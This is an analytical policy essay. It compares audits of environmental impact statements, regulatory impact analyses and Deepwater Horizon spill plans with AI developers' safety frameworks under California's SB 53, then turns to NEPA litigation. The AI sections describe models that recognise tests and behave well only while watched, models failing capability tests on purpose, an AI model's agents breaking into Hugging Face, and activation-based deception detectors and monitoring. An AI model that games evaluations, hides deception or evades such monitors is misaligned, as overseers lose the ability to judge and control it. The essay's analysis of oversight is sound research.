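An audit that starts with the written forecasts will tend to miss effects the forecasts left out. The American team tried to correct for this through 120 interviews with people who knew the projects, and found only three unanticipated effects. The British team found six. These low numbers are encouraging, but they include only effects that somebody noticed. The one harmful surprise in the American audit, in which dredging stirred up poisons in the harbor at Tacoma, Washington, was discovered only because later studies had found that the sediment was toxic.

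The US War Department's surveys of railroad routes to the Pacific, made between 1853 and 1855, are a much older example of the problem. They compared mountain passes, snow, fuel and cost. The government approved a route that the reports had not compared, so an auditor could have checked few of their forecasts against the finished line. Even a full check would have missed one of the railroad's worst effects. As Thompson and Wetzel point out in the same Canadian volume, the reports did not mention that the railroad might help bring the bison, the continent's most important wild animal, close to extinction.

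The audits also leave out projects that never went ahead. If an EIS led an agency to abandon a bad dam, nobody can test its forecasts about that dam. Nor can anyone test forecasts about the alternatives an agency rejected. An EIS may describe the chosen route for a highway accurately but exaggerate the drawbacks of the other routes, and later measurements will not reveal the exaggeration.

A forecast can also be wrong because the project changed. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal submitted in 2006 by EPA official Teena Reichgott, notes that agencies typically carry out the environmental review when the design is about 30% complete. Thirty-six years after NEPA took effect, the proposal reported "limited or no information" on how accurate the predictions were. Reichgott suggested checking 20 completed transportation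 projects, for $100,000 to $249,000. The Energy Department was then paying contractors more than five times the upper figure to prepare a typical EIS.

The proposal is now marked "archived". More recent work has not filled the gap. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a page from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, still reports only a handful of studies that try to verify predictions. The best American figures therefore describe documents about 50 years old. Modelling has improved a great deal since then, but nobody has repeated the audit on a comparable sample of recent statements, so it is unclear whether the forecasts have improved too.

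### Scorecards for regulatory analyses

Researchers have usually judged RIAs by their contents rather than by what happened afterward. This takes fewer resources and lets them cover many more documents.

Hahn and Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, scored 74 EPA analyses written between 1982 and 1999. Their scorecard has 79 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the analysis puts a dollar value on at least some benefits. All 74 put a dollar value on some costs, and about half did so for some benefits. Sixty-nine percent of the analyses gave no figure for net benefits (benefits minus costs). Fourteen examined no alternatives, although the executive orders clearly required it. The scores showed no clear trend across the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations.

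Some of the gaps were understandable, because many environmental benefits are hard to price. But of the 39 analyses that put dollar values on at least some costs and some benefits, 16 did not report the difference between them. Two others estimated how many lives a rule would save but did not convert that number into dollars, though government economists have standard values for a life saved.

An earlier study that Hahn coauthored may help explain why. It covered 31 analyses with enough data to work out net benefits. Benefits exceeded costs for three-quarters of the rules where the agency had reported net benefits itself, but for only a third of those where it had not. An agency that suspects its rule will fail this test has a reason not to calculate the figure. That reason is the *E* of the earlier inequality, the expected harm to the agency from having bad news on record. Agencies may instead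 leave out the figure when many benefits have no price, since the result would look misleadingly bad. A sample of 31 cannot separate these explanations.

A yes-or-no scorecard is easy for other researchers to repeat, but, as Hahn and Dudley concede, it gives an analysis credit for containing a number whether or not the number is right. The EPA's analysis of its ozone standard scored very well, yet critics found that its cost estimates lacked support and that it ignored ozone's role in blocking ultraviolet light. The scorecard is also harsh on some kinds of rule. Disclosure rules, such as the EPA's requirement that more industries report their toxic releases, score low because nobody can easily put a price on what the public learns. An analysis of SB 53 would have the same difficulty.

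The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, used a more demanding method. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) reports the results for 130 major rules that federal agencies proposed from 2008 to 2013. Two trained readers scored each analysis from 0 (little or no relevant content) to 5 (a complete analysis with at least one best practice).

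| Criterion | Average score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Does the analysis show that a problem exists, and what causes it? | 2.2 | 5 |
| Does it assess a broad range of alternatives? | 2.7 | 5 |
| Does it show that the rule will produce benefits? | 3.2 | 5 |
| Does it assess the costs? | 2.6 | 5 |
| **Quality, all four together** | **10.7** | **20** |
| Does the agency explain how it used the analysis? | 2.3 | 5 |
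| Does it explain what part net benefits played in its decision? | 2.4 | 5 |

The quality of the analyses varied widely, with scores ranging from 2 to 18 out of 20. Agencies gave a reasonably thorough account of the problem for 55 of the rules, but supported their theory of its cause with reasonably thorough evidence for only 17.

In an example Ellig gives, Congress had ordered the Department of Agriculture to inspect catfish processing plants, and the department estimated how many cases of salmonella poisoning its rule would prevent. In the previous 20 years there had been one outbreak that catfish might have caused. The department assumed that catfish carry salmonella as often as chickens do, and so made the specific and testable but absurd forecast that inspections would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish.

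For 77 of the 130 rules, or 59%, the agency gave a weak explanation or none of how any part of the analysis affected its decision. Ellig writes that the agency offered no explanation for these rules, but the chart of the results counts every rule that scored from 0 to 2 for use, and on the project's scale a 2 means "some relevant discussion with some documentation". The average of 2.3 would also be nearly impossible if all 77 had scored 0 or 1.

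Even a good explanation would not prove that the analysis mattered, since the readers could see only what the agency claimed. An agency might also have used an analysis without saying so, because opponents can challenge an analysis in court if the agency relies on it.

The project also scored 108 rules on whether agencies had prepared for a later check of the results, and only one rule came with a reasonably complete framework for it. This helps explain why there are so few audits. An agency that sets no measurable goal and names no data source makes a later check expensive and makes it less likely that anyone will find its mistakes.

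Both scorecards come from organizations with a stake in the debate over regulation. Hahn and Dudley worked at a joint center of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two think tanks that rely on private donations. The Mercatus Center's donors have included foundations of the Koch family, whose companies must comply with many federal rules. These ties do not make the scores wrong, and both projects published their data and used criteria that follow President Clinton's executive order and official guidance. Studies of the European Commission's impact assessments in the 2000s also found similar weaknesses.

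The funders' interests matter more for what the scorecards leave out. The scorecards cover only rules that an agency proposed, so an agency never loses points for failing to regulate a serious danger. They also give credit for quantification, which tends to favor effects that have a market price, as compliance costs usually do.

### Predicted and actual costs

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, compared regulators' cost forecasts for environmental and workplace safety rules with later studies of the actual costs. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 out of 25 rules and underestimated it for 6.

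The total cost of a rule is the amount of pollution control that firms carry out multiplied by the cost per unit, and regulators can get either one wrong. A list of overestimated costs doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose the EPA expects 100 plants to install filters at $1 million each, for a total of $100 million. If a new filter costs only $500,000, the total falls to $50 million and the public still gets the expected reduction in pollution. The total also falls to $50 million if only 50 plants obey the rule, but then the public gets half the expected reduction.

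The published version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), found errors of both kinds. Regulators misjudged quantities because they did not know how much firms would have done without the rule, and because some firms did not comply. Where regulators overestimated the cost per unit, unforeseen new technology seems to have been an important reason, especially for rules that gave firms a financial incentive to find cheaper methods.

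Counting how often regulators overestimate costs cannot prove that they exaggerate them on average. Suppose a regulator always forecasts a cost of $100 million, and the true cost is $90 million in nine cases out of ten and $190 million in the tenth. The true cost averages $100 million, so the forecasts have no bias on average, even though 90% of them are overestimates.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost causes a different problem. If the true cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is again right on average. But the two ratios are 2 and 0.67, and their average of 1.33 looks like a 33% exaggeration.

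Later studies suggest that estimates of benefits are as unreliable as estimates of costs. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reviewed 34 before-and-after comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both. According to *Presume Much*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, regulators overestimated the benefits by at least 25% for 10 of the 22 rules or requirements examined, were relatively accurate for six and underestimated six. Cato concludes that regulators "generally bungle their estimates". The figures do show many large errors, but when costs and benefits are both too high by a similar percentage, comparing them often still shows correctly which is larger.

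Evidence on the actual costs of rules remains thin. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, a working paper from the EPA's economics center, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) found peer-reviewed studies of actual costs for 13 significant EPA rules. Most of those studies examined how firms complied, and only some offered evidence on cost per unit. Researchers can study only rules that have data, and those rules may not be typical.

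### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. BP's Macondo well, beneath the rig, leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days, about 4.9 million barrels by the government's estimate. BP and its regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had together produced thousands of pages about the risk of a spill.

The regulator had written full environmental impact statements for its national leasing program and for groups of lease sales in the Gulf. In one assessment, it estimated that a large spill would most likely be 4,600 barrels, roughly a thousandth of what escaped from BP's Macondo well in 2010, and that most of the oil would disperse within ten days. When BP submitted its plan for the well in 2009, the regulator assumed the earlier documents had covered the risks and approved the plan under a categorical exclusion, which exempted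 it from further environmental study. The law gave the regulator only 30 days to decide on such plans, which left little time for a new study, so nobody wrote an environmental study of what a blowout at that well could do.

In its plan for the well, BP called it "unlikely that an accidental surface or subsurface oil spill would occur". The disaster did not strictly prove this wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. If BP had given a probability, readers could at least have compared it with the industry's record of blowouts. BP also stated in the plan that it did not have to supply a blowout scenario, which was apparently correct under the regulator's rules at the time.

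For the cleanup, BP relied on a response plan of more than 500 pages that covered all its operations in the Gulf. The plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the region's sensitive wildlife, though none of them live there. Its expert contacts included a sea turtle specialist who had died in 2005, four years before the regulator approved the plan. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that BP had copied material on wildlife from federal websites without checking whether it applied to the Gulf. The plan also used identical language to describe the shoreline effects of three worst-case spills, though they ranged from about 28,000 to 250,000 barrels.

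On 15 June 2010 a House subcommittee questioned executives of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Its staff had compared the five companies' oil spill response plans for the Gulf of Mexico. The chairman, Edward Markey of Massachusetts, said their content was 90% identical. Like BP's plan, three of the other four mentioned walruses, and two gave a telephone number for the same dead expert. The same consulting firm had prepared all five plans.

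Some of this overlap was legitimate because the companies drilled in the same waters and hired the same cleanup contractors, so accurate descriptions of their boats and equipment would have been similar in every plan. The walruses are better evidence of boilerplate than the 90% figure, because they show that neither the companies nor the regulator had read the wildlife section with the Gulf in mind. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called their inclusion an embarrassment. He also told the subcommittee that the industry was not well equipped to deal with a major spill. This was much more candid than the plans, and closer to Lee Clarke's 1999 argument about such documents.

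The plan's most important claim was specific. BP stated that its contractors could recover about 490,000 barrels of oil a day. Skimming boats collected about 3% of the oil, or some 150,000 barrels, in three months, which is less than a third of what the plan claimed for a single day. The 490,000-barrel figure came from adding up the rated capacity of the equipment, which assumed that skimmers could work in thick, concentrated oil. But at Macondo the oil rose through about 5,000 feet of water and spread over a huge area.

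A reviewer checking for boilerplate would have caught the walruses but could easily have missed the error in the recovery figure, which was precise and looked technical. To find it, the reviewer would have needed to check how much oil skimmers had recovered in earlier spills. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, they recovered less than a tenth of the spilled oil.

In June 2010 the Interior Department told companies that their plans for new offshore wells must include a blowout scenario. Each plan had to estimate the well's highest possible flow and show the assumptions and calculations behind the estimate, so that the regulator's engineers could check them.

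## What AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to

SB 53 lists the topics that an AI developer's safety framework must cover and lets the developer decide what to promise about them, so California can enforce little beyond what the developer chose to write. The law requires nothing as definite as the blowout estimates that oil companies had to supply after Deepwater Horizon.

### How a framework works

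A framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will apply certain safeguards, and if the safeguards aren't ready, it will wait. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which uses the term "capability threshold" for the point at which an ability "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations".

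OpenAI, for example, sets two thresholds for a model's hacking ability, High and Critical, and tests whether models have reached either. According to its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. If the safeguards are missing, OpenAI has committed to hold back the High model and to halt further development of the Critical one.

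In August 2026, early evidence suggested that a model called Astra might be Critical, and OpenAI acted before it was sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company monitored every use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. The threshold was only part of the reason for the response, because OpenAI also cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also decided the framework no longer went far enough and was rewriting it by mid-August.

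The wording of a commitment determines whether anyone can show that a company broke it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a firm commitment about models it rates High: "We do not deploy" them until their risks are "sufficiently minimized". An outsider who found such a model on sale with no safeguards could show that OpenAI had broken that commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much looser one from xAI, which "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if its risks are "material and unjustifiable". Because of the word "may", xAI would not break this commitment by leaving the system running.

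Even OpenAI's firmly worded sentence depends on the word "sufficiently", and the company's leadership decides what is sufficient. Several frameworks also make a company's safety obligations depend on its competitors. Meta's threshold, in the version that Stelling and colleagues read, applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's would not have met it. Anthropic's framework let the company weaken its required safeguards if a competitor had equally dangerous models without them. If one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking a commitment.

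It is also unclear which document binds a company, and no court has ruled on the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices match California's SB 53 and the EU Code, and that the older Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher objects that Anthropic's detailed Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53 is less detailed and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on this subject. If Gallagher is right, a company can prevent the state from enforcing its most specific promises by putting them in the voluntary document.

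### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Twelve did, and in December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks. Six other companies that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing.

The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, adapted to AI. They fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% for a topic the company never mentions, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial treatment and 50% for decent treatment with important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first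 three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Finding risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
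| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **21%** | **17%** | **16%** | **18%** |
| **Best existing text on every criterion** | **75%** | **54%** | **39%** | **47%** | **54%** |

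The low totals alone prove little, since Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. But an imaginary company that copied the best passage any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median (last row). So lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the shortfall, at least in governance, where this composite scores 75% and AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In analysis the composite scores only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this part well.

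However, the composite may be somewhat too generous. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five leading developers. A company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can easily make an ambitious promise, because it doesn't expect to have to keep it soon. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

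Some criteria fared badly almost everywhere:

- Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%.
- No company scored above 10% for stating how likely a given harm would have to be before it became unacceptable.
- No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attempts to get around them that may succeed.
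- All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.
- The median score for measures against a model escaping human control was 6%.

Companies did best at describing how they will decide whether to go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They explain this much better than how much risk they will accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. The old environmental impact statements rarely gave probabilities either. Culhane's team found one numerical probability among 1,105 forecasts. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is also far higher than that of SB 53, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

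The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework can outscore a careful one with a terse framework. A company can also earn points for having a threshold that is set too high for anything to reach. Rankings also depend on what is measured. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

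The scores are also partly out of date, because at least six of the twelve companies have since replaced the text that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, and by July 2026 the company was on version 3.4. One newer assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), judges that Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision improved the framework overall, partly through a stricter security standard. It also finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Governance was Google DeepMind's weakest area in the earlier scores too.

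### Changes that the developer does not point out

Because companies revise their frameworks often, a reader who knows what a company promised last year may not notice that the promise has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. It then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies.

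Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. Each material change then falls into one of three classes, depending on what someone would learn from the company's explanation alone:

- **Announced.** Meta used to promise not to release a model above its "high" risk threshold. It now promises to deploy such a model only with sufficient safeguards, and its change log states this.
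- **Partly announced.** Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but not that the reviews became less frequent.
- **Silent.** OpenAI once committed to keep enabling outside research and government access for model releases. The next version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentions the difference.

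The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

**strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes**

**lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes**

Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 shows how the formula works. Of 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new, which makes five material changes. Anthropic published a short change log, a version history and a redline, which is a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Without the redline, one change is silent and another is partly announced. The strict rate counts both and is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The lenient rate counts only the silent change and is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. With the redline, Zhu counts both rates as zero.

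That zero is partly a matter of definition. A redline shows which words changed, but not which edits matter or whether they weaken the commitment, and Anthropic did not say anywhere whether two of the five changes weakened or strengthened its commitments. A patient reader could work it out by comparing the old wording with the new, which is still far easier than comparing two entire policies.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some explanation, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The companies fully announced 140 of the changes, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate, which counts every change that was not fully announced, is 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes that were not mentioned, is 30%.

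| Type of change | Number | Strict: silent or partly announced | Lenient: silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 130 (70%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) | 16 (30%) |
| Newly added | 151 | 94 (62%) | 41 (27%) |
| **All** | **392** | **252 (64%)** | **118 (30%)** |

The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no explanation of any revision, so Zhu leaves them out of these rates. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

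By the strict standard, companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the lenient standard, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% against 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies were about as likely to mention the general subject of either kind of change, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind changed a threshold for automated AI research from progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to progress accelerating from "historical rates". When it announced that version, Google DeepMind (2025) described its threshold definitions as "sharpened".

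Counting new commitments hardly changes Zhu's silent rate, which is 64% with them and 66% without. It matters much more for Zhu's finding that 75% of changes weaken or remove a commitment, which leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. If each addition counted as a strengthening, the 75% would fall to 48%. That probably understates the weakening, because adding a commitment that says a company "may" do something does not fully make up for deleting one that says it "will". Still, the 75% figure shows only that companies usually weakened or removed the existing commitments they changed, not that frameworks are becoming weaker overall.

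The study has other limits. Language models from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and the only human coder was Zhu, who had also written the rules. Two other Claude models re-coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. On whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, agreement was only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate barely changed, so the strict figure deserves more trust. Zhu had no comparable figure for other industries, so it is unknown whether 64% is unusual. Silence also doesn't prove intent,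 since the people who write a change log may describe only the changes they were thinking about.

SB 53 does little to prevent unannounced changes, because a company must publish a justification with a new version but need not list what changed. Anthropic's explanation of its largest revision, in February 2026, ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced or only partly announced. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. This would take very little work, since word-processing software can produce a redline in seconds and Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions.

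Microsoft's slower reviews may be another side effect of SB 53. The company seems to have adopted the law's minimum, a yearly review, as its new standard.

### Whether tests can support the claims

Even a firm framework depends on someone finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers mostly check this with behavioral tests, giving the model tasks and studying what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests, however well run, cannot establish some of the most important safety claims.

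Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times to learn whether it would sabotage its overseers, and the model behaves well every time. The model may have no tendency to sabotage them, or it may recognize the tests and behave well only while they last. The results would be the same in either case, so the developer cannot use them to tell which is true. The same problem applies to tests for dangerous skills, because a model can fail on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a formal argument to reach the same conclusion, that tests show the least a model can do but set no upper limit on its abilities unless the model cooperates.

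Seth and Sankarapu accept testing as sufficient for showing that a model has an ability, or for measuring bias, but they object to using it to show that hidden aims or deception are absent. This limit of testing is also becoming more of a practical problem. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

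A test can be good evidence without being proof. A clean record supports the claim that a model is safe if an unsafe model would have been less likely to produce it. If a deceptive model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing itself in each test, and the tests were independent, it would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 in a row. Seth and Sankarapu's argument applies fully only to a model that never reveals its deception in tests. Developers can also test for the skills that deception requires, such as recognizing that it is being tested and acting without detection. A model that lacks those skills is unlikely to be hiding much.

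Google DeepMind built an argument of this second kind, and an outside team examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found "moderate" support for narrow claims, such as the claim that current models did not reliably show the specific behaviors tested. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. So the reply works for models that are poor at deception, but it gets weaker as models improve and the answer matters more.

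Seth and Sankarapu compare this with aviation, where physics limits the ways a machine can fail and engineers know most of them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, acknowledges a similar difficulty. It calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any major training run continues. But it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make it hard to build safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

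Looking inside the model may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. That is impressive, but if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, there would be about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer caught. OpenAI now runs detectors of this general type on its own training and tests. Outside reviewers usually can't, because they lack access to the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which reviewers would reproduce such evidence on secure machines, but they expect it to work at first only for models much smaller than the leading ones. If the method fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

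SB 53 may be narrower than its title suggests, since it does not require proof that a model has no hidden aims. A developer could comply honestly by saying "Our tests could not rule this out." That answer can also be useful if the developer's framework attaches a consequence to it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI similarly acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical. Such a rule calls for caution when tests are weak, while one that applies only after a test proves danger would let developers proceed. But if developers can never rule out some risk, every new model will cross the threshold, which will then no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

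Incentives matter more when the evidence is unclear. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Still, it is the *E* in the earlier inequality, the disadvantage of putting bad news on record, and it affects a judgment that outsiders can hardly check. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause.

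### The case for flexible wording

Companies have a reasonable argument against committing to too much in advance. Anthropic describes good risk governance in a fast-changing field as "proportional, iterative, and exportable". According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of prescription as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

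Astra supports part of this argument. OpenAI wrote the current version of its framework in 2025, and by August 2026 its safeguards included detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step of its output. After one of the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the model's work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the company had committed in 2025 to a fixed list of safeguards, it might have followed the list and still been unprepared.

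But the framework fixed when OpenAI had to act. It required safeguards for a Critical model during development but left open what they would be. The case for flexibility is mostly about the choice of safeguards, which depends on future research. That case is much weaker for xAI's "may", which leaves open whether the company will act at all.

Numbers in thresholds are a harder case, because a company can easily pick the wrong one. Google DeepMind may have had good reason to doubt that "2x" was the right threshold for automated AI research, but it could have replaced the number with a better one and explained why. "Historical rates" can include recent years, so if AI progress speeds up, the baseline rises too and the threshold becomes harder to reach.

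## What review by courts changes

NEPA's text was about as loose as that of many AI safety frameworks. Congress asked for a "detailed statement" without defining "detailed", and nobody in the legislative debates discussed whether courts would review one. The first environmental impact statements (EISs) were correspondingly thin. State highway departments drafted 423 of them between June and August 1971, most under 15 pages long (Bennon and Wilson, 2023, *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*). Judges, more than Congress or the White House, made it risky for agencies to neglect these statements.

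### How judges made the duty enforceable

The decisive case concerned a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's rules, its staff wrote an environmental statement that accompanied the license application, but the board hearing the application could ignore the statement unless someone raised an environmental objection. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected those rules. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that Congress had not meant the Act to be a "paper tiger". The Commission had to weigh environmental effects itself at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected. Courts would intervene if an agency skipped the procedure, but they would usually let a decision they disliked stand if the agency had followed it.

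Courts came to ask whether an agency had taken a "hard look" at the effects of its project. A judge applying this standard checks that the agency studied the main effects and the reasonable alternatives, answered serious criticism, and gave reasons that fit its evidence. In a case about a dam, the judge could stop construction if the agency had never counted the fish, but would not decide whether the fishery is worth more than the electricity.

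NEPA gives nobody a right to sue, so challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets people harmed by a final agency action challenge it in federal court. They can sue over a finding of no significant impact, a categorical exclusion, or the decision that follows a final EIS, but not over a draft EIS. They also need standing, which means they must personally have a concrete injury. A national organization that merely cares about rivers has standing only if one of its members uses the affected river, for example to fish, but large organizations can usually find such a member. By March 1973, challengers had filed 363 NEPA suits and won 51 injunctions, according to figures that Bennon and Wilson cite.

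### The breeder reactor case

Later in 1973 the same court applied the Act to an entire technology. Wright (1973), in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, had to decide whether the Commission owed an EIS for its program to develop a new nuclear reactor, the "fast breeder". The reactor would turn common uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, which can. In about ten years, a typical plant would make enough fuel for itself and a second reactor of similar size. President Nixon had promised a demonstration plant by 1980. The government was spending over $100 million a year on the program and expected to spend more than $2 billion in all. The Commission predicted that by 2000 breeders would have as much generating capacity as all US power plants had in 1973.

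The Commission accepted that it owed a statement for each test facility and demonstration plant. It denied owing one for the whole program, arguing that NEPA covered facilities rather than research, and that forecasting the effects of a future industry would mean looking into a "crystal ball". A lower court had agreed that no statement was due yet.

Wright rejected the first argument because no utility could build a breeder until somebody had developed it, so developing the technology affected the environment as surely as licensing a plant did. Research spending also narrows later choices, because once a government has paid to make one technology commercially ready, the investment becomes a reason to use it, and the alternatives it did not fund are not ready. The Commission admitted that the program had slowed work on other breeder designs.

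Wright answered the crystal ball objection by pointing out that an agency always has to forecast if it studies effects before acting. The law let the Commission describe the power industry of 2000 in less detail than a highway agency would use for next year's traffic, and state plainly which effects were unknown, but it could not refuse to forecast. The Commission had already used a published cost-benefit analysis that ran past 2000 to persuade Congress to fund the program, though the analysis did not try to quantify any environmental costs. It also expected the country to have some 600,000 cubic feet of high-level radioactive waste by 2000. Wright reasoned that if the Commission's forecasts were good enough for requesting money, similar forecasts were good enough for planning where to put the waste.

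The harder question was when to write the statement. An early one would contain guesswork, and a late one would be accurate but useless, because the money would be spent. This is the dilemma that Collingridge described seven years later. Wright proposed weighing four questions:

- How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon?
- How much is already known about its effects and about the alternatives?
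- How far is the program committing resources and closing off options?
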